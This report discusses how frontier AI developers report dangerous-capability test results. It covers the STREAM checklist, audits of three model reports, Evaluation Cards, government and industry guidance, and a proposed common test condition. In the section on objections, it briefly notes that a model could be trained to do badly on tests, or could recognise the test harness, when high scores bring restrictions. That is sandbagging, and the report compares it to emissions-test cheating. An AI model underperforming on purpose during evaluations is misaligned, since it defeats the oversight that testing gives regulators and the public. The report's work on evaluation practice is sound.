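The model report has to include the information even if the test's maker has published it elsewhere, so that readers have all the evidence in one place. Developers can leave out hazardous details without losing points if an independent body has seen those details and vouches for them in the report.

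STREAM measures the quality of reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for describing a bad test well. It also has two limits for comparing developers. First, it applies to one report at a time, so two developers could both earn full marks after running the same test with incompatible settings, although readers could at least see the mismatch. Second, none of the 28 criteria covers tests that a developer ran but left out of its report.

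McCaslin and colleagues think extending the standard to cyber security and AI self-improvement would be relatively straightforward. Under the first version, developers whose tests have a model carry out a long task with tools should already state the number of subtasks, what counts as success, and which tools and software environment the model had. A cyber version would also need to cover at least whether the target's own defences were on and how the testers treated cheating. In 2025, researchers proposed an Agentic Benchmark Checklist for agentic tests in general. Under it, testers disclose a benchmark's known flaws and how they dealt with them.

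### Three model reports marked against STREAM

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so the audit doesn't show whether the companies would follow a standard they knew about. Reed and colleagues also chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time. Other companies had published too little to compare.

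For most tests, two analysts marked the report independently and wrote down their reasons. All three members of the team then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. Because time was short, only one analyst made the first assessment of Google's report, but all three discussed it in detail. Finally, the team sent its verdicts to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

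All three auditors had helped write STREAM, so they knew what each criterion meant. They accept, however, that reasonable observers could disagree with some of their verdicts on the reports.

The results varied a good deal, even within one company's report:

| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
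| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Parts of LAB-Bench (its best result) | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology and WMDP (its joint best results) | 5 of 19 |

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly in one or more of the three reports, and eight of those were met fully. A developer that had copied the best example for each criterion could therefore have at least partly met 16 on a single test, five more than Anthropic did on its best-documented test. Some of this would have been easy, because details such as the number of questions and the experts' scores were already in the test makers' papers.

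No report met the other seven criteria. The missing information included sample questions, full details of elicitation, and what evidence would have led the developer to a different conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and without a sample, readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the dangerous parts blacked out, which would reveal little to attackers and carry a much lower risk of contamination than publishing the whole set.

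The missing elicitation details are the most serious gap for anyone comparing developers, because nobody can adjust for settings they don't know. Yet STREAM gives a good description of the graders as many points as a good description of the harness. Two reports with the same total can therefore differ greatly in how well they support a comparison, so readers need to know which criteria are missing as well as how many.

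The findings are also more than a year old. OpenAI has since begun to publish thresholds for its newest biology tests and scores at several levels of reasoning effort, both of which would help it meet criteria it met poorly or not at all in 2025. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports had become more detailed over time, but three reports from one season can't establish a trend.

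### Evaluation Cards

Checklists like STREAM have to be filled in by hand. Reuel and colleagues argue that such forms duplicate work and that few organisations have adopted them. Their alternative, Evaluation Cards, uses software to collect public information and put it into one format. Evaluation Cards is separate from *EvalCards* (2025), another proposed reporting format.

To decide what a card should contain, Reuel and colleagues extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers on AI testing and sorted them into five stages: design, preparation, running the test, maintenance and publication. Developers don't have to fill in every field, because even a partly completed card can be compared with others.

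The most useful feature for comparing developers is a five-part label for each score: the family of tests, any larger collection it belongs to, the individual test, the part of the test, and the metric. On the virology test, the label for xAI's Grok 4 score would list "text only" as the part, and the label for OpenAI's o3 score would list "single answer" as the metric. Readers could then see that neither score is directly comparable with Astra's score on the full multiple-response test.

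The software also adds four kinds of warning or label. They show whether basic settings are missing, how complete the documentation is, whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and whether different versions or sources disagree.

But software can't recover a setting that the developer never published. Across the benchmarks in the collection, the median card was only 10.7% complete. The cards also leave out most decisions made before a test, such as which tests the developer planned to run, because published documents rarely include them. Evaluation Cards can therefore organise what developers disclose, but a standard like STREAM is still needed to get them to disclose more.

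### Guidance from governments and industry

In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced a draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guide is voluntary, and one of its three parts covers the analysis and reporting of results. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. The draft also treats internet access during a test as an especially important choice, because a model might find the answers online.

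Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the draft's advice to consider publishing results for each task and to release transcripts. It also recommends that testers run each task several times and report how much the outcome varies. Suppose model A always solves the same seven of ten tasks, while model B solves each of the ten 70% of the time. Both average 70%. With four attempts per task, A still solves 70%, but B solves about 99% (1 − 0.3⁴). If the tasks are cyber attacks that an attacker can retry, B is the more dangerous model, and only results from repeated runs of each task would show this.

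The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes and agencies, gave more detailed advice for outside testers in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends that testers always score different models' answers in the same way. They may adapt prompts and settings to each model to measure its best performance, provided they record what they tried, what they discarded and why.

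The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends tuning the setup on one set of questions and calculating the final score on another. The second set is typically 20–30% of the total, though this is only a rule of thumb. On the 322-question virology test, it would contain 64 to 97 questions. For a model that scores 56%, the standard error would rise from 2.8 percentage points to between 5 and 6.

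The network also suggests that testers compare their early results with the developer's published score and investigate any large difference. This is a sensible way to discover a faulty version of the model, but it could make re-runs less independent. If testers keep adjusting the setup until the scores match and then stop, they may repeat the developer's under-elicitation. Publishing the first result as well as the final one would let readers see how much the adjustments changed the score.

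The network's guidance doesn't cover agentic tests, which include most of the important cyber and autonomy tests. For those it refers testers to other documents, including NIST's draft and an example protocol from METR.

Developers have also discussed what they should disclose. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information about biology tests into three levels:

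| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Public | Results and methods for public benchmarks, models tested, participants' expertise, a sample question, limitations |
| Trusted networks | Full threat models, detailed methods, details of elicitation |
| Private | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private question sets |

The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, recommends full public reporting of methods and results on public benchmarks, so it is hard for developers to justify leaving out the number of attempts or how they treated refusals. Many experts wanted developers to publish the details of elicitation, but there was not enough agreement to put them in the public level. As a compromise, the Forum suggests giving the hours spent on elicitation or the general types of tools used.

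Some experts consulted by the Forum thought developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Such a claim depends on good elicitation, as with Astra's below-threshold score on the AAV capsid test, so readers need more detail to judge it.

### A minimum list for comparing developers

A developer could publish everything in STREAM and still make a comparison difficult by changing its methods from one release to the next. But comparing scores on a shared test doesn't require all 28 criteria. The five sources of divergence, together with chance, suggest nine items:

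| Item | What the developer should state | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Test version and task list | The version, the number of tasks and any left out | Coverage and difficulty |
| Checkpoint and safeguards | The exact model version and which protections were active | Elicitation |
| Harness and budget | Software, tools, internet access, reasoning effort, and limits on time, turns and tokens | Elicitation |
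| Attempts and metric | The number of attempts, how they were combined and who or what marked them | Scoring |
| Refusals | How many there were and how they counted | Scoring |
| Uncertainty | The number of runs and the margin of error, ideally with results for each task | Chance |
| Baseline | Who took the test, under what conditions, and which statistic the developer used | Human baseline |
| Deviations | Changes from the test maker's method or the developer's last report, with reasons | All five sources |
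| Tests run but not reported | The name of each test and the reason for the missing score | Coverage |

STREAM already includes most of the first seven items, as well as the item on changes from the test maker's method. This checklist adds changes since the developer's last report and the list of unreported tests. Both help readers look for slant, which may show only in a pattern of choices across tests and releases.

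OpenAI's 55.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the virology test is a useful example because SecureBio measured 53.5% for the same model. The public information about OpenAI's score, and what a reader would still need for a close comparison with SecureBio's, is as follows:

| Item | Known about OpenAI's 55.5% | Still blank |
|---|---|---|
| Test version and task list | Multiple-response, 350 questions | Which questions, since SecureBio had counted 322 |
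| Checkpoint and safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol as of July 2026 | Which version of Sol produced SecureBio's 53.5% |
| Harness and budget | Highest score from several levels of reasoning effort | How the prompts and tools differed from SecureBio's |
| Attempts and metric | Credit only for a fully correct selection | Number of runs |
| Refusals | – | How many questions Sol refused |
| Uncertainty | Standard error of about 2.7 points, calculated from the number of questions | Variation between runs |
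| Baseline | 36 virologists with a mean of 22.1%; threshold near their 78th percentile | The experts' time limit, resources and pay |
| Deviations | SecureBio's recommended answer format | Reason for the different number of questions |
| Tests run but not reported | – | A full list of the biology tests OpenAI ran |

Every item has a blank, but three missing facts would settle most of the uncertainty about the two-point gap: which questions each organisation used, how many times it ran them, and how many the model refused. OpenAI and SecureBio could probably publish all three in a short paragraph.

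The blank for unreported tests differs from the others because OpenAI may have none to disclose. A statement that the list is complete would help, since a developer would take a greater risk by making a false statement than by staying silent.

### Why medical checklists don't transfer whole

Developers publish their own model reports, so no journal editor can reject one that leaves out the number of attempts. A test maker that controls access to its questions has some of an editor's power, because it could provide the test only to developers that agree to publish the nine items. This wouldn't work for tests that anyone can download, and a test maker that depends on developers for money or access to models might be reluctant to insist on this condition.

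Lack of time also makes reporting harder. McCaslin and colleagues point out that several teams often produce a model report together, under commercial pressure and shortly before a launch. They designed STREAM so that developers could meet many of its criteria in a few sentences, but even a short checklist is easier to complete if the teams record each test's settings as they run it.

AI developers also have no equivalent of the trial registry that COMPare used to find the changes. The International Network describes preregistration as best practice for AI testing. Under its approach, testers plan the experiments, draft the results report and have both approved before they start work on the model. At that point, a developer could deposit its list of tests and indicative thresholds with an outside body. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish in advance what combination of results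 would indicate a substantially higher risk, but remain free to change their minds as they learn more.

A registry would be harder to design for AI than for medicine because a medical trial has a clear start, whereas AI developers test many checkpoints during training. If they had to register every quick check, the important results would be lost among thousands of minor ones. A more practical registry would cover the tests planned for release candidates and any earlier result that the developer uses to justify a safety decision.

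Finally, some of the information is dangerous to publish. CONSORT requires a treatment to be described in enough detail for other doctors to repeat it. The same level of detail about a harness that writes working exploits could help an attacker. STREAM's solution depends on how thorough the independent body is. A statement that it examined every run and repeated some would be much more reassuring than a statement that the testing was adequate. Most shared tests would need this arrangement for only a few parts of the setup, because none of the nine items requires developers to publish a dangerous question, a prompt or a working exploit.

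## A common test condition for all developers

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic both completed every item on the minimum checklist for the same cyber test, but one allowed 300 turns and the other set no limit. Readers would know exactly how the two runs differed, but not what either model would have scored under the other company's limit. No general formula can convert one score into the other, because the same change helps some models more than others. For example, looser limits roughly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench, but they might help a Claude model much more or much less. Subtracting one company's score from the other's makes sense only if both models were run under the same conditions.

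### Two scores for each model

Each developer could report two scores on every shared test, one from running its model under the reference condition and one from using the best elicitation it could find.

Reference scores show which model does better with the same equipment. Outsiders with access to a model can check its reference score by repeating the run. The best-elicitation score is an estimate of what the model could do for a capable attacker, so the developer should compare that score with its indicative threshold.

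Here is an invented example, a cyber test with 400 tasks and an indicative threshold of 60%:

| Invented scores | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference condition | 52% | 42% | A, by 10 points |
| Best elicitation | 58% | 67% | B, by 9 points |
| Gain from elicitation | 6 points | 25 points | |

Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 points on a test of this size, so both leads are probably real. Model A would be more useful to an attacker with only basic tools, but an attacker who could match B's setup would get more from model B, the only one that crosses the threshold.

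If each developer could choose which score to publish, model A's developer might report 58% and model B's developer 42%. A would then seem to be 16 points ahead, and both models would seem to be below the threshold.

Model A may have gained little because the reference harness already suits it well, or because its developer did not try hard to improve on the harness. An outside tester could try B's methods on A. If A then scored 70%, that would show its developer had under-elicited it at 58%, though not necessarily on purpose.

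### What the reference condition has to fix

| Setting | A workable rule |
|---|---|
| Task version | One frozen release; if a task breaks for one developer, everyone drops it |
| Harness | One public program, with the same tools, internet access, context management and automatic messages |
| Budget | The same limits on tokens, turns and time |
| Attempts | The same number at every task, with a separate record of each result |
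| Safeguards | A safeguards-off model, with a count of any refusals that remain |
| Scoring | One grader, and fixed rules for partial credit, refusals and cheating |

The budget is the hardest of these to set fairly, since every kind of limit puts some models at a disadvantage. One solution is to set generous limits and have developers report how many attempts reached them. If 2% of A's attempts ran out of budget and 30% of B's did, B's score probably understates its ability.

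For reasoning effort, the closest equivalent to a common setting is probably the highest level that each developer offers, within the shared budget.

The number of attempts is simpler to standardize. If every developer makes five attempts at each task and publishes each result, readers can calculate any score from pass@1 to pass@5.

### Who keeps the private questions

A reference condition works best with questions that no developer has seen. Max Fenkell, head of global policy at Scale AI, told FedScoop that models overfit to widely distributed tests, meaning they do better on those tests than on new questions of the same kind. He argued that governments should have their own tests.

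An organization that doesn't build competing models needs to hold the questions. A nonprofit test maker such as SecureBio has the expertise, but it depends on developers for early access to models. A contractor such as Scale has more staff, but it works for private companies as well as governments. A government institute depends less on the companies and can handle secret material, though a foreign developer might not trust it. An industry body could get every member to take part, but it would be testing its own members' models.

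Even a trustworthy custodian has to send the questions to a model that usually runs on the developer's own computers, where the developer could record them. Under Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign the Code agree not to train their models on the inputs or outputs of outside evaluators' test runs without permission. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a company kept this promise.

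Splitting the questions between two custodians would give some warning of a leak. If a test had 600 questions, each custodian could hold a random 300. A model that did much better on one half may have seen those questions in training. The gap would have to be about 8 points to be distinguishable from chance, so this check would miss small leaks.

### Linking an old version to a new one

When a test saturates, its maker has to replace it with a harder version, and scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. School exams have the same problem. Examiners often solve it by repeating some questions from one year to the next, and AI testers could do the same.

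A common method gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + exp(b − θ)).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, and testers often set it at the average difficulty of the test's questions. The same question therefore gets a lower difficulty score in a harder test, and the size of the drop shows how far apart the two scales' zero points are.

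Suppose the shared questions have an average difficulty of 1.2 on the old test's scale and −0.3 on the new one's. Testers add the difference, 1.5, to every ability measured on the new test. If an older model scored 2.0 on the old scale and a newer model scores 1.1 on the new one, the newer model's ability is 2.6 on the old scale, 0.6 higher than the older model's. On a question of difficulty 2.0 on the old scale, the older model would succeed 50% of the time and the newer one about 65%.

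The shared questions have to be ones that strong models still sometimes get wrong, because a question that every model answers correctly gives almost no information about its difficulty. The test maker therefore has to prepare the new version before the old one is fully saturated. If answers to the shared questions leaked into training data, those questions would look easier than they are, and newer models would seem to have improved more than they had. Testers can drop shared questions that have become easier much faster than the rest. Developers could also run an older model on the new version to get a second estimate of the link between the two versions.

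If the 279 questions in the latest virology test all come from the 322 that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could link the two sets of results by rescoring Astra's existing answers to those 279 questions, without running the model again.

### Objections to a common condition

A single harness will suit some models better than others, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest. The reference score therefore shows how models rank with that particular harness. A developer can report the second score to show what its model can do with a better harness. Test makers could also offer two reference harnesses and see whether the ranking changes.

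Developers might also train their models for the reference condition. Where a high score brings restrictions, a developer might train a model to do badly. Volkswagen cheated in a similar way, with software that cut pollution only during the official emissions test. New private questions make it harder to train for high scores, but they don't stop a model from recognising the harness. A model that does far better outside the reference condition is worth investigating. But good elicitation can also produce this gap, so model B's 25-point gain would not be evidence of cheating.

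Question sets are cheap to run twice. For long tasks, all developers could run the same random sample. Using 200 of ExploitGym's 869 tasks would cut the cost of the reference run by about three quarters, with a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. The best-elicitation run costs more, but some companies have already promised something similar. METR found in December 2025 that the safety policies of seven out of 12 developers committed them to drawing out a model's full capabilities.

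A ranking could show attackers which model to steal or misuse, although companies already advertise many of their cyber scores. The public reference harness would give attackers little help, because its purpose is to treat models alike and it can be fairly basic. Developers could keep their best harnesses private and have a trusted tester confirm the second score. For the most sensitive tests, the custodian could publish only whether two models' scores differed by more than chance would explain.

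Competition law may limit how far rival companies can coordinate. Agreeing on a public test method is a form of standard-setting, which is common in other industries. Exchanging unpublished results or launch dates, or agreeing to delay products, would be riskier. Companies could reduce the risk by letting a test maker or government agency set the test condition and by deciding separately how to respond to their own scores. The EU Code encourages companies to share evaluation methods and infrastructure but also reminds them to comply with other EU law.

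Developers already discuss related questions through the Frontier Model Forum. In its report on cyber risk, the Forum points out that companies use vague terms such as "significant" help for attackers. It warns that this could make it harder to establish safety benchmarks that organisations can reliably compare. A reference condition would make the scores comparable, but companies could still disagree about how much help is significant.

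### What current rules require

None of the main rules on frontier AI requires common tests, common settings or comparable results:

| Rule | Status | Main duty that affects test scores |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act | Report test methods, scoring and elicitation to the regulator |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models |
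| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Much the same as California's |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding, with safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Have an outside auditor or evaluator assess the company's controls |

The EU Code has the most detailed requirements. Signatories must give the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, all the test results that matter for understanding severe risks. They must also describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These requirements cover much of the checklist. Companies can also comply with the AI Act in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

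The Code also requires state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what the relevant attackers could do. This requirement is close to the best-elicitation score, but each company chooses its own methods. The Anthropic entry in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 results in weapons-related tests. Another company could meet the same requirement with a different token limit and number of attempts.

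The AI Office can compare developers better than the public can, because it receives reports that are redacted only where national security laws require it. Companies publish only summaries, and only when these are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

The Code calls for one direct comparison of scores, between a company's model and a "safe reference model". If the company's model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and meets certain other conditions, the company can skip some duties, including outside evaluation. The company needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, including its parameters, so it will usually choose one of its own, and the results won't help readers compare rivals. The exemption gives companies another reason to prefer low scores.

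California's law lets developers choose their own tests and requires large developers to describe how they define and assess their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. New York's amended law and the Illinois law follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three. Only Illinois requires independent audits.

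Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor with access to unredacted documents reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and reporting. The audit covers each developer's compliance with its own framework, so two developers could both pass after using different tests. Developers must also publish machine-readable summaries of their risk assessments, to make their claims easier to verify. That would help software collect the results, but scores from different setups still wouldn't be comparable.

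The White House accord, a one-page document that six companies signed in September 2026, is even less specific. It names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, but the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Those meetings could produce a reference condition. The government might also be able to run one itself. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that in June the president ordered a voluntary system for the government to scrutinize frontier models before release.

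State laws could then give a voluntary standard some force. California and Illinois require large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices into their frameworks. If the standards agency NIST or the companies adopted a reference condition, a developer could still decline to use it but would have to publicly explain its approach to such standards.
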